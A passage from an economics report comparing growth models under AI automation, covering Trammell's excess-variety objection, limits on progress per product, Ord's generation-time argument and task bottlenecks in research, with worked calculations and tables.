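Automating more of goods production pushes the economy toward the same threshold. At θ = 4, growth reaches 6% when α rises from ⅓ to ½, and is no longer steady once α reaches ⅔. The threshold was nearly the same, 0.68, in the semi-endogenous calculation with fully automated research, but for a different reason. Capital in that model has to grow fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas, whereas in this model ideas don't get harder to find and variety provides the additional growth.

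These growth rates depend heavily on people continuing to value new products as much as they do now. With 4% annual growth in the number of products, a constant population would have about 50 times as many after a century. If establishments stand in for products, as in Aghion and colleagues' calibration, today's average of about 18 employees per establishment would fall to about one employee for every three products. If people stopped caring much about the difference between the ten-thousandth product and the next, v would shrink and income growth would fall toward the 2% that comes from quality improvements.

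The range of products also has to grow in proportion to machine research. If a 10% increase in machine research brought only 9% more product lines, research per line would rise and growth would eventually explode. The rise would be very slow, though, since a hundredfold increase in machine research would raise research per line by only 58%.

### What a launch costs once machines can do it

Aghion and colleagues assume that the cost of entry rises with the productivity of the economy. Will that still be true when AI agents design the product, write the software and run the first sales campaign?

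The rate at which firms improve products in their model depends on the ratio of launch cost to improvement cost, so what happens to growth depends on who does each kind of research:

| Who launches products | Who improves them | What happens to the rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| People | People | Constant |
| People | Machines | Rises along with wages |
| Machines | Machines | Constant |
| Machines | People | Falls as wages rise |

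The mixed cases are the unstable ones. Suppose machines take over product improvement at the same cost as people, and that cost then stays fixed in goods while launches still need human labor. Wages initially rise 2% a year, so improvement gets cheaper relative to launching, firms improve their products faster, and wages rise faster still. In a rough calculation that uses the paper's calibration and applies its long-run formula at every moment, growth rises from 2% to 6.4% in about 20 years. The ceiling on how fast a firm can improve one product would end this rise sooner. With a ceiling of 6%, growth would level off at 3.6% after about 12 years.

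If machines handled launches while improvements still needed people, launches would keep getting cheaper relative to improvements, and growth would come to rely on variety. This seems plausible in fields where AI can produce a working first version quickly but refining it takes experience with customers.

Launches might stay expensive even with capable machines, because each new product needs some of the limited time of regulators, distributors and buyers. New products also have to start at a certain fraction of average quality, and reaching it may take more machine work as the average rises. Howitt's complexity argument would then apply to launches as well as improvements.

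Wages have so far risen with technology, so entry costs that follow wages have looked like entry costs that follow technology. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines become perfect substitutes for workers, wages could stagnate or grow slowly while output growth accelerates, and could even fall if natural resources are scarce. Historical data on entry costs therefore can't show whether they would follow wages or technology after automation.

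### When machines also make the goods

All the steady-growth results so far, including Howitt's, assume that people remain essential in goods production. Capital per effective worker stabilizes only because each additional machine adds less output when there are no additional workers to use it. If machines could make everything, so that Y = A·K, capital would grow faster than A·L, research per product line would rise despite growing complexity, and the result would be a Type II explosion.

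A fully endogenous model can still avoid that if something limits how fast each product can improve. Perhaps no research team, however large, can redesign a factory in five minutes. Technology then grows at a constant rate, which produces the simplest Type I explosion.

If technology grows 2% a year instead of 1%, with the same starting values as in the earlier example of such an explosion, output growth rises from 4% a year to 11% after 35 years and 25% after 70.

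Doubling δ has no effect in this economy if research is already constrained by the limit on each product. If it isn't, and technology growth doubles to 4%, output growth reaches 27% after 35 years instead of 11%. In that case, a one-off gain in research productivity permanently speeds up the acceleration, a stronger effect than the growth effect in the 1992 model.

This milder path requires that the product range not grow with the machines, or that variety be worth nothing. When machines make all the goods, α is 1, so α + v is above 1 whenever variety has any value. Even if technology stopped improving, the growing range alone would produce a singularity after 75 years, given θ = 4 and initial output growth of 4% a year (this report's calculation, ignoring depreciation). *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* concludes that with bounded progress per product, output would grow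 "at best double-exponentially". The condition on α + v suggests that this conclusion also requires a limit on what variety adds.

Limits on land and other natural resources would make the path milder still. Trammell and Korinek show that if resources keep a fixed 5% share of income, steady technical progress leads to steady growth, even with full automation. If income per person grows 2% a year today, its growth would rise to roughly 27% a year and stay there. With variety also in the model, growth stays steady only if v is below the resource share, so a 5% share requires θ above 21.

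A second limit applies if machines can build more machines but people are still needed to make what consumers buy. Consumption then grows only α times as fast as capital. In the 2% example, capital would be growing 23% a year after 70 years, and consumption about 8%.

### Milder or more extreme than the semi-endogenous forecast

In the table below, technology initially grows 2% a year and the population is constant. The semi-endogenous rows use the US estimate of 1−φ = 3.1. All the examples are this report's own calculations.

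| Assumptions | Long-run growth | Example | Effect of doubling δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully endogenous: research uses output or capital and gets costlier with technology, and the range follows people | Steady | 2% | Permanent rise to 3.2% or 3.6% |
| Fully endogenous: machine research at constant cost, and the range follows people | Type II explosion | Technology growth of 4% after 31 years, singularity after a little over 70 | Singularity after about 45 years |
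| Fully endogenous: machines improve and launch products at constant cost | Steady if α + v is below 1 | 4% at θ = 4 | Up to 8%, but nothing if firms only launch more products |
| Fully endogenous: machines also make all goods, with limited progress per line and no gain from variety | Type I explosion | 11% after 35 years, 25% after 70 | Faster acceleration, or nothing if the limit binds |
| Semi-endogenous: machines do research only | Fades | 1% after 24 years | Level effect of about 39% |
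| Semi-endogenous: machines do everything | Type II explosion | 9% after 35 years, about 40% after 70 | Earlier singularity |

If machines take over research and people keep making the goods, the three fully endogenous models all predict higher growth than the semi-endogenous one. In the semi-endogenous model, ideas get harder to find faster than machines accumulate. Growth stays steady in Howitt's model, because research gets harder only in proportion to technology, and speeds up in the other two.

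If machines take over everything, the order can reverse. The semi-endogenous economy reaches a singularity after a little over 80 years, because nothing limits how fast a large enough research effort can improve technology. The fully endogenous economy with limited progress per product never reaches one. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* also makes the general point that taking the fully endogenous view seriously widens the range of forecasts in both directions.

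However, "milder" describes only the distant future. In the example, the fully endogenous economy with limited progress grows faster than the semi-endogenous one for nearly 60 years. Its technology keeps improving by 2% a year from the start, while progress in the semi-endogenous economy slows to about 1.4% before the machines become numerous enough to speed it up again. The semi-endogenous economy then quickly overtakes the fully endogenous one. For planning over the next few decades, the limit on progress per product matters less than whether technology growth slows.

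## The excess-variety objection and limits on progress per product

Fully endogenous models have a serious problem unless something limits how fast each product can improve. Philip Trammell makes this argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects*, first circulated in 2025 as *Endogenous Growth and Excess Variety*. He gives a less technical account in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*.

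Trammell leans toward the semi-endogenous explanation, but he worried that people forecasting the effects of AI relied on it too heavily, partly because its main proponent, Jones, was also interested in AI. So he examined what automation would do if the fully endogenous models were right. Tom Davidson had already noticed in 2021 that, in one of Peretto's models, growth would usually explode if society stopped adding products and kept its research effort constant. Trammell found a worse version of this problem in almost every model in the family.

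### How dropping products speeds up growth

The earlier country has 1,000 researchers on 100 product lines, each improving by 2% a year. If it drops 90 of the lines and moves everybody to the other ten, each remaining line has 100 researchers and, with λ = 1, improves by 20% a year.

Consumers lose 90 products, and with an elasticity of substitution of θ = 4, this loss of variety immediately cuts income by 54%. But income catches up with its old path in a little over four years, and after fifty years it is nearly 3,800 times what it would have been.

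In general, if the country cuts its range to 1/m of what it was, income after t years, compared with no cut, is

m^(−v) · e^(g·(m^λ − 1)·t)

where v = 1/(θ−1) is the value of variety and g is the original growth rate of quality. The first factor is the loss of variety and the second is the gain from faster improvement. The loss in logarithms is only v · ln m, while the gain rises with m^λ, so a bigger cut eventually pays off sooner than a smaller one. These figures, calculated here, use θ = 4, λ = 1 and g = 2%:

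| Products kept | Income on the first day | Time until income catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 79% of before | 12 years |
| A tenth | 46% | 4 years |
| A hundredth | 22% | 9 months |
| A thousandth | 10% | 6 weeks |
| A millionth | 1% | 2 hours |

As the range of products shrinks toward zero, so does the time before the cut yields a net gain in output. Trammell concludes that in these models an economy could produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time. Ordinary diminishing returns only delay the gain. At λ = ½, keeping a hundredth of the products takes eight and a half years to yield a net gain instead of nine months, but a large enough cut still does so almost immediately.

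### Whether old products can replace new ones

The result depends on how easily the remaining products can replace the ones that disappear, which θ measures. At θ = 2, the gains from dropping 90% of products take about 13 years to outweigh the loss. For that to take 50 years, θ would have to be about 1.26, and dropping 90% of products would then cut income by a factor of about 8,000.

Fully endogenous models cannot easily assume that products are such poor substitutes for each other. With a constant population, their product range stays constant and growth comes from improving the same products forever. This is a sensible use of researchers only if people who have more or better versions of the old products don't badly miss new products that nobody invented. But in that case they wouldn't badly miss existing products if they lost them, either.

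A reader of Trammell's post asked whether different preferences could save the models, for example if people eventually have enough of each product and no quantity of the old ones makes up for a missing new one. Trammell thinks this could work, with some effort. As people get their fill of existing products, they will give up more and more of them for the same percentage increase in variety, so new products contribute more and more to growth. To keep measured growth steady, the modeler has to assume either that firms start out worse at making each new product than they did the last, or that later products cost more to launch, so the number of products grows more slowly than the population. He calls such assumptions somewhat ad hoc.

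People might also value variety for its own sake, for example because they like owning something unusual. Trammell doubts that this explains most of it, since there are many brands of pencil and few people express themselves through pencils. He prefers the standard explanation, in which each entrepreneur needs a slightly different product to have any market power. (The two explanations don't exclude each other, and clothes probably fit the first one better than pencils do.)

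### How literally to take the experiment

Infinite output requires two idealizations. The number of products has to be able to shrink toward zero, though a real economy can't have half a product. Researchers also have to be able to switch products instantly, but an expert on film cameras would need time to become an expert on vaccines.

Trammell's estimate of the size of the problem doesn't assume that product variety falls close to zero. He finds that, under standard assumptions, permanently reducing variety to early modern levels would make people about as well off as if they stayed on their old growth path with every present and future income multiplied by 100 (a hundredfold level effect).

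A rough calculation made here gives a similar figure. It assumes that the product range has grown in step with world population, which has risen about twelvefold since the early eighteenth century. Cutting the range to a twelfth would then raise quality growth from 2% to 24% a year. If people value the logarithm of their income and discount the future at 4% a year, 22 extra points of growth are equivalent to a gain of 0.22/0.04 = 5.5 in log income. The lost variety lowers log income by 0.83. The net gain of 4.67 is equivalent to multiplying income by about 107. The multiple is sensitive to the discount rate, at about 670 for a rate of 3% and 36 for a rate of 5%, but the gain is huge in every case.

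Trammell also asks why nobody has done this. Any country could have dropped most of its products and paid for research on the rest, and perhaps a large firm or a charity could have too. The government would have to subsidize the research, because researchers who improve an existing product don't get a monopoly on it. The objection is strong, though a single small country might gain less than the formula implies if its researchers depend on discoveries made elsewhere. More generally, improvements in one product often come from work on another, as when better electronic sensors improved cameras, so a world with a twelfth of the products would have fewer sources of improvement. The simple models leave out this effect, which would have to be very large to cancel a hundredfold gain.

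Trammell thinks that two of Peretto's newer models, one from 2018 and one written with Massari in 2025, avoid the need for exact conditions on φ and β but make excess variety even more extreme.

### Young's way out

Trammell identifies Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects* as one early model that avoids the infinite gain. A firm's up-front cost in Young's model rises exponentially with the quality it targets, so the ratio of new quality to old depends on the logarithm of the firm's spending, and the growth rate depends on the logarithm of that logarithm. Returns diminish severely, since each tenfold increase in spending adds the same amount to the quality ratio.

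At θ = 4, firms in Young's model spend about 20 times the cost parameter f on each product. If the economy keeps only a tenth of its products, it can spend 200 times f on each one. Quality then improves in each period by 1.77 times the old ratio, and income makes up for the lost variety after about 1.35 periods. If it keeps only a millionth, it needs about 2.7 periods. So bigger cuts take longer to pay off in this model, whereas in the others they pay off almost at once, and no cut can pay off in less than one period. (This is a derivation made here.)

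How much Young's assumption helps depends on the length of a period, the time before other firms can build on an improvement. His model leaves that length open. If a period is one year, keeping only a tenth of the products would raise quality growth from 2% a year to 80%, which is no longer infinite but still absurd, and the cut would pay off in about 16 months. If a period is 25 years, growth would rise only to about 4.3%, and the cut would take 34 years to pay off. Young's assumption therefore makes the existing range of products look reasonable only if knowledge also spreads slowly.

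### A cap on quality growth

In response to Trammell, Aghion and colleagues added their limit on how fast a firm can improve its product. Under this limit, moving workers away from new-product research can raise growth only by a bounded amount, while the loss of variety lowers welfare immediately. They argue that a planner in their model would therefore not always want to improve every product at the maximum rate, and that collapsing the range of products could never bring unbounded gains.

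Their second reply concerns how products disappear. A planner can't delete products, because in the model a product leaves the market only when its quality falls far enough below the average. Ideas for improving a product also run out after about four years on average, so a planner who stopped all launches would soon have nothing left to improve. The planner can therefore choose a smaller range, but new products must keep replacing old ones.

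Aghion and colleagues also prove that the market in their model divides labor efficiently among producing goods, improving them and launching new ones. A new product benefits consumers in ways its maker can't charge for, but it also takes profit from rivals, and the two effects exactly cancel. However, the planner in this proof takes average quality as given, and so ignores that better products today let future products start from a higher quality. Trammell's objection depends on this effect. Aghion and colleagues do not solve the problem of a planner who takes it into account.

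Their calibration allows a rough answer. In it, firms improve their products by 4.4% a year, and doubling the improvement rate takes four times the research per product. Suppose the planner shrinks the range of products until the same improvement workers can push every remaining product to the limit. The table below, calculated for this report, ignores the transition and discounts the future at 4%, as before.

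| Limit on improvement per product | Products kept | Long-run growth | Gain, as a multiple of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% a year | 53% | 3.6% | 1.2 |
| 10% a year | 19% | 7.6% | 2.4 |
| 20% a year | 5% | 17.6% | 18 |
| 28% a year | 2% | 25.6% | About 100 |

The waste is modest if the limit is 6%, but as large as in Trammell's estimate if the limit is 28%. So the reply works only if the limit is slightly above 4.4%, the rate that firms already choose, and nothing in the model explains why it should be.

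A low limit on progress per product also weakens the effect of AI on growth, as in the earlier example with a 6% ceiling. The limit prevents absurd gains, but it also removes much of the difference between the model and a semi-endogenous one.

### Is there really such a limit?

Trammell has become more skeptical of this assumption. In 2025 he thought even an extreme limit "doesn't seem so crazy", but in the 2026 version he calls severely diminishing returns "empirically questionable".

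The calibration of Aghion and colleagues somewhat supports this doubt. Their λ of ½ for improvement research, which matches an earlier study of innovation by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors, implies ordinary diminishing returns. The cap would work only if returns stayed ordinary up to 4.4% a year and vanished soon afterwards.

Computer chips are another difficulty. Their density rose about 35% a year, so a limit of 6% clearly doesn't apply to them. Progress on chips stayed steady while research on them kept growing, which could mean that the industry had reached a limit or that chip ideas were getting harder to find. Even if chips did reach a limit, 35% is too high to defend the models if other products could improve that fast. But the limit may be low for most of what people buy, such as haircuts.

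Trammell's other objection is that if returns to research on each product diminish severely, more researchers would hardly have sped up growth even if the number of products had stayed constant. The diminishing returns would then explain nearly all of why growth has stayed steady. He concludes that the growing number of products is probably not the main reason.

This seems right for a hard limit close to today's rate, but it is less clear for Young's formula with a long period. With 25-year periods, five times the research per product would raise growth from 2.0% to 3.7% a year. That scale effect is smaller than in the first models, but it should still have been visible in the statistics. Product proliferation would still be needed to explain why it wasn't.

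### What automation does in each case

If each product can be improved only so far, Trammell expects full automation to bring at most double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. This is the Type I explosion already derived for an economy where machines make all the goods.

The alternative is that the economy has been wasting most of its research all along. Each entrepreneur needs a separate patent or trade secret, so researchers keep inventing slightly different versions of existing products, and society gets more variety in return. Trammell finds this explanation much less plausible, but it has more extreme implications for AI.

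Automated researchers could then bring very fast growth just by coordinating better. If a tenth as many researchers worked on a hundredth of the products, each product would have ten times as many researchers and, at λ = 1, would improve by 20% a year. The AI systems wouldn't have to build anything, copy themselves or be smarter than people. Trammell points out that they wouldn't even have to outnumber the human researchers of several generations ago. By contrast, in models where accumulation makes growth explosive, growth speeds up only as the economy builds more machines.

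It isn't obvious why AI would solve a problem that people haven't. In this account, the obstacle is finding someone to pay for research that earns no monopoly, and a company that owns a million AI researchers would still want a monopoly. A government could fund the work, but governments could already have funded human researchers to do it. AI would help if the difficulty were getting many specialists to agree on a few projects, or if one company did so much of the world's research that it could profit from improvements shared across many products. Neither case would require full automation, and concentrating research in one company would cause other problems.

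### The minimum time for an improvement

In 2025 Trammell defended a limit on progress per product by arguing that no research team could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. More researchers may help to redesign the line, but building the new version, running it and finding its faults still takes time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord studies the same kind of limit in AI research, a minimum generation time that rules out a singularity.

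Ord proves a more exact condition. Output becomes infinite at a finite date, a singularity, only if generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and if the improvements add up without limit. The timing matters much more than the size of the improvements. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time grows without bound, so there is no singularity even if each generation multiplies capability by an enormous and growing factor. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, there is a singularity even if each generation adds only a small and shrinking amount, provided these amounts still add up without limit.

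A minimum generation time caps the growth rate only if the gain per generation is also limited. Aghion and colleagues' limit on quality growth can be read as combining the two. If redesigning a product takes at least six months and improves it by at most 10%, it can't improve by more than 21% a year. Young's model also has a fixed period, and a firm can buy an improvement of any size, but larger improvements quickly become unaffordable.

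Ord also finds cases where growth accelerates forever but capability never becomes infinite. If capability A grows at a rate proportional to log A, it follows a double exponential, the same shape as Trammell's upper bound for an automated economy with limited progress per product. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of AI researchers grew. In the continuous equations that economists normally use, such cases fall in a narrow zone between exponential growth and a singularity. If each round of improvement takes time, they are the normal result of accelerating growth. For example, if monthly growth kept rising by ten percentage points a month, from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, output would be finite at every date, even though the first few months would look like the start of a singularity.

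Trammell's double exponential assumes that automation leaves the maximum rate of improvement per product unchanged. In Ord's account, AI shortens the generation time as it takes over more of the work, so growth speeds up until that time reaches its minimum. If a product gets 5% better with each redesign, and AI cuts the time for a redesign from a year to a month, the product's maximum improvement rises from 5% a year to about 80%. While the generation time is falling, growth could easily exceed a forecast based on today's limit.

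How far the time can fall depends on the kind of work. Ord's examples range from seconds for an AI system to rewrite the software around it, to months for designing a better training method, to decades for replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips. The fastest loops change only a small part of the whole system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the slower loops don't advance. For most consumer products, the slow steps are probably physical tests, factory changes and approvals, and AI can speed those up only as far as it can do without the people and equipment involved.

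## Research tasks that still need people

The fastest growth paths described so far need machines to do all of the research, or enough of it to make up for the people who do the rest. Research may not work like that. A drug project involves reading the literature, designing molecules, running trials on patients and dealing with the regulator. A thousand times as many candidate molecules won't help much if the same doctors have to run the trials at the same speed.

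Aghion, Jones and Jones model this by treating research as a long list of tasks, all of them necessary. Machines do a share b of the tasks and people do the rest. K is the amount of machine work and S the number of human researchers. Write τ for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case. Aghion, Jones and Jones assume that it is below 1. Total research effort is then

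F = [ b · (K/b)^ρ + (1−b) · (S/(1−b))^ρ ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (τ−1)/τ

K/b is the machine work on each automated task, and S/(1−b) is the human work on each of the others. At τ = ½ the formula simplifies to

F = 1 / ( b²/K + (1−b)²/S )

Suppose 100 researchers produce 100 units of research effort without machines. Machines then take over half the tasks, and on those tasks one machine does the work of one person.

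| Machines | Research effort |
|---|---|
| 100 | 200 |
| 300 | 300 |
| 900 | 360 |
| No limit | 400 |

Tripling the machines from 300 to 900 adds only 20%, and no number of machines can push the effort past 400. Doubling the researchers would double that ceiling. When machines are plentiful, research effort is therefore C · S, where

C = (1−b)^(−1/(1−τ))

The ceiling can still be very high. If machines do 90% of the tasks, C is 100 at τ = ½. But most of that gain depends on researchers moving to the remaining tasks. If nine in ten lost their jobs instead, effort would rise only tenfold (this report's calculation).

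### One rise in the automated share

With λ = 1 and no dilution across products, the common idea equation becomes

growth rate of A = δ · C · S · A^(φ−1)

C multiplies δ, so a one-off rise in the automated share of tasks has the same effect as a one-off gain in research productivity. If that share rises from half to three quarters and stays there, C rises from 4 to 16. Growth becomes permanently four times as fast if φ = 1, but if φ is below 1 it speeds up only temporarily and the long-run rate doesn't change. With the American estimate of 1−φ = 3.1, technology ends up 4^(1/3.1) = 1.56 times as high as it would have been.

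Aghion, Jones and Jones find the same split between a growth effect and a level effect. So a bottleneck doesn't settle the dispute between the two families of models. It limits how much AI can add to research effort, and φ determines whether the addition fades. (In the fully endogenous models with a growing product range, the growth effect also requires that firms don't respond by launching more products.)

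### Automation that never quite finishes

Machines might instead keep taking over tasks without ever reaching the last one. Suppose a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks becomes automated each year. Then 1−b shrinks at the rate x, and C grows at

gC = x / (1−τ)

Effective research effort, C · S, grows at gC + gS, where gS is the growth rate of the number of researchers. Steady growth again requires research effort and A^(1−φ) to grow at the same rate, so

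gA = (gC + gS) / (1−φ)

The equation is Jones's semi-endogenous formula with one more term. If φ = ½, τ = ½ and half a percent of the remaining human tasks becomes automated each year, technology grows 2% a year with a constant number of researchers, so long-run growth no longer needs a growing population. A hundred researchers who start with 1,000 tasks have 500 left after about 140 years, so each task gets twice as much of their time.

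The formula assumes that people are always the scarce input, which requires machine work to grow faster than C · S. In the simplest version, where people make all the goods, machine work grows only as fast as output. Aghion, Jones and Jones note that this condition on machine work holds if φ is above zero. But the American estimate of 1−φ = 3.1 means φ = −2.1. With a constant population, machine work then becomes the scarce input and growth dies out.

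The general rule derived here is that continuing automation of research can sustain growth with a constant population only if the feedback index Γ would exceed 1 once machines did all the research. Partly automated research can't keep advancing faster than fully automated research. With the American estimate and a population growing 1% a year, continuing automation can't raise technology growth above 0.48% a year, the figure for fully automated research. Faster growth requires machines that improve quickly or that also take over the production of goods.

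The path of automation is also an assumption in this model. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have proposed that people invent new tasks as machines take over old ones. If new human research tasks appeared as fast as machines took over existing ones, b would stay constant and gC would be zero.

### Machines that find breakthroughs and people who finish them

Human bottlenecks could do more harm in a world of creative destruction, because firms pay for human research only if they expect to keep the profits for a while. In an appendix, Aghion, Jones and Jones extend the 1992 model to two stages. A breakthrough, such as a new general-purpose technology, arrives at a yearly rate B, which AI can make arbitrarily high. People must then turn it into a product, which X researchers do at the rate δX. When there is no breakthrough to develop, everyone makes goods.

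A new product passes through two periods. Until the next breakthrough arrives, its maker earns π₂ a year and nobody is working to displace it. After that, it earns π₁ a year until researchers finish the next product. With profits and values measured relative to the current level of technology, the product is worth

V₂ = (π₂ + B · V₁) / (r + B) at first, and V₁ = π₁ / (r + δX) once a breakthrough is waiting

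Aghion, Jones and Jones conclude that as B goes to infinity, the reward for human research falls to zero, people stop doing it, and growth ends.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the printed equations. B appears in both the numerator and the denominator of V₂, so as B grows without limit, V₂ approaches V₁, the value of an innovation in the 1992 model. The share of people doing research also returns to its level in the 1992 model. The table, calculated for this report, uses the earlier example, in which the one-stage model gave 2.0% growth.

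| Average wait for a breakthrough | Share doing research while one is waiting | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 78% | 1.5% |
| 1 year | 20% | 2.1% |
| 5 weeks | 17% | 2.0% |
| None | 17% | 2.0% |

Faster displacement reduces growth only slightly between the second row and the last, because the leader keeps its market until people finish the next product, no matter how many breakthroughs are waiting. The slow human stage limits growth but also protects the profits that pay for human research.

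Growth would end if a breakthrough wiped out the old product's profits on the day it arrived. V₁ would then be zero, V₂ would be π₂/(r + B), and a high enough B would make V₂ too small to justify research. In the example, with wages set as before, people would stop doing research once breakthroughs came more often than about every seven years. This could happen if AI let rivals copy an existing product immediately. Elsewhere in the chapter, Aghion, Jones and Jones expect AI to make reverse engineering easier and think too much imitation would discourage innovators, but the two-stage model doesn't include copying.

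They also qualify the result. If machines could do the second stage too, growth wouldn't taper off and could again become explosive. The model also treats faster breakthroughs as free. If somebody had to pay for them, the incentive to pay would vanish along with the human research that makes them useful, so B would never become infinite. They add in a footnote that very advanced AI might make breakthroughs almost free, which would bring the problem back.

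### When more AI makes firms cautious

Bazzichi and colleagues also find a slowdown, but for a different reason. In their model τ is 1, so the remaining human tasks never cap research. Instead, firms become more cautious because a big step opens up more opportunities for the next innovator, so more firms enter and the leader loses its place sooner. If bigger steps didn't open up more opportunities, more automation would always lead firms to take bigger steps.

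With the paper's baseline numbers, innovation steps get bigger until AI does about 80% of research tasks and then shrink, while growth keeps rising. In another simulation, where big steps open up more opportunities and research firms get in each other's way less, step size peaks when AI does about 25% of the tasks and growth peaks at about 70%.

Solving the model for this report with those numbers gives growth about eight times as fast at the peak as with no AI. As AI's share of research then approaches 100%, growth falls by only about 7% of its peak rate, so it remains far faster than with no AI. Bazzichi and colleagues chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism and didn't fit them to data, so other values could give a larger drop.

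The steady growth rates also depend on the price of AI rising in proportion to technology, as wages do. Howitt's model relies on a similar assumption about research costs, which is just as open to doubt here.

### How tight the bottlenecks are

The task model's results depend on τ and on how fast tasks become automated. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume a value for τ, estimate the speed of automation from American data since 1950, and simulate the future.

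One reason to set τ, the elasticity of substitution, at 0.3 is that most studies find that machines and workers are hard to substitute for each other. Computers are another reason for a low value. Chips now have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If τ were above 1, that share should have risen as computing became cheaper.

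An elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3 makes bottlenecks severe. If AI did all the work that software now does, with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by about 1%. If it did the same for all cognitive work, about a third of GDP, the gain would be about 19%. These calculations assume that displaced workers do nothing. If they moved into the remaining human tasks and the stock of machines stayed the same, the gain from automating cognitive work would be about 48% (calculated here).

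To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, with about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks becoming automated each year. Machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, because machines would have kept improving at tasks that no longer limited output.

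For the simulations they take 1−φ = 3, so ideas get harder to find quickly. Research uses the same output as everything else, which means that the same bottlenecks slow research and the production of goods. Their version of the feedback index, Φ, is

Φ = λ/(1−φ) · [ effect of ideas on people + s/(1−s) · effect of ideas on machines ]

where s is capital's long-run share of income, 36%. A 1% rise in the stock of ideas makes people 0.5% better at their tasks and machines 4.13% better. So Φ = ⅓ · (0.5 + 0.57 · 4.13) = 0.95, just below the threshold for an explosion. If machines everywhere improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, Φ would be 2.06.

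| | Machines improve as in the past | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth of income per person | 2.0% now, 2.5% by 2075 | 4.2% at the start, over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Very long run | About 19% a year | Infinite income shortly before 2060 |

In the last row, the share of human tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. If 3% of tasks could never be automated, growth would eventually fall to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better. On the slower path, this limit makes almost no difference for the next 75 years.

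The slow path is slow because of weak links, the paper's term for essential tasks that hold back everything else. But because Φ is close to 1, one doubling of research productivity would eventually multiply income by 2^(Φ/(1−Φ)), or about 500,000 (derived here from the paper's equations), though that would take many centuries.

The 19% is fragile for the same reason. At Φ = 0.90 it would be 9%, and at 0.97 it would be 32%. If the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the paper's approximate formula would give a Φ of about 0.57 and long-run growth of about 1.3%. In January the authors called their use of ChatGPT the "key 'weak link'" in the results. The income gain from faster growth by 2060 was 19% in that version and is 13% in the March version. Even the 13% seems to have the wrong date, because growth that climbs steadily from 2.0% to 2.5% by 2075 would raise income by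 only about 7.5% by 2060 and by 13% in the early 2070s.

Jones's May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), has slightly faster growth on the slow path and much faster growth on the other, reaching 13% by 2040. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a July blog post by Bayesian Investor, reports that τ has since been lowered to 0.2. A lower τ tightens bottlenecks, so other parts of the calibration have presumably changed too.

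### Whether people will stay the bottleneck

Jones argues that computers can invert matrices very quickly but that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. That example is already weakening, since Bazzichi and colleagues list generating hypotheses and designing experiments among the things AI now helps scientists do. Jones and Tonetti's other examples of tasks likely to need people for decades, such as caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten class, are more convincing but aren't research tasks. A model in which research and goods share the same bottlenecks could therefore overstate how hard research is to automate.

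Bayesian Investor objects that τ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human, and predicts robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI that learns across many tasks could have affected them much. This is a fair criticism of extrapolating from the past rate of automation. The robot forecast is much shakier because it extends the rapid progress on software and other cognitive tasks to physical work, where there is less evidence.

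Replacing people wouldn't remove every bottleneck. Aghion, Jones and Jones note that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much better they can get. Investment can relieve a bottleneck if the scarce input is something an economy can build more of, such as robots or electricity, but not if it is the time that physical tests take.

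## Models that combine both mechanisms

Whether or not people remain a bottleneck, a one-off gain in research productivity raises growth permanently only if φ is exactly 1 and, when the population is growing, β is exactly 1 too. Economists call such requirements knife-edge conditions because the slightest deviation eventually changes the result. Some have tried to build models that don't need one, while others have combined both mechanisms in a single model to work out which dominates.

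### What a small deviation does

Suppose research per product line stays constant and technology starts out growing 2% a year. Growth after t years is then

2% / (1 + (1−φ) · 0.02 · t)

| φ | After 50 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2.11% | 4.00% |
| 1 | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 0.95 | 1.90% | 1.33% |
| −2.1 (the American estimate) | 0.49% | 0.06% |

At φ = 0.95, technology is only about 2% lower after 50 years than it would have been at φ = 1, but it is 85% lower after 500 years. At φ = 1.05, growth becomes infinite after 1,000 years.

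A doubling of research productivity behaves in much the same way. At φ = 1, the doubling makes technology 2.7 times as high after 50 years as it would otherwise have been. At φ = 0.95, the figure is 2.5 times. The gain is a level effect in the second case, but it keeps building until technology is about a million times as high. (These figures are calculated here.)

Growth also changes slowly when β deviates from 1. With β = 0.95 and φ = 1, a population growing 1% a year would raise growth from 2% to 2.05% after 50 years and 2.57% after 500.

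Jones wrote in 2004 that nothing in the evidence necessarily ruled out φ = 0.95, and that the economics of 0.95 and 1 couldn't be very different. So the requirement that φ equal exactly 1 isn't a strong objection in itself. It is harder to explain why φ should be anywhere near 1, when it could as easily be ½ or −2.

### Why every steady-growth model needs an exact condition

Jones's own form of the criticism applies well beyond research. Steady growth requires some quantity in the model to increase each year by a fixed proportion of itself, and models differ in which quantity that is. To test a model, he suggests holding people's decisions constant, doubling that quantity, and asking whether its yearly increase would double too.

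| Source of steady growth | Would its yearly increase double? |
|---|---|
| Capital | Only if twice the capital meant twice the output, while capital's share of income suggests an exponent of about a third |
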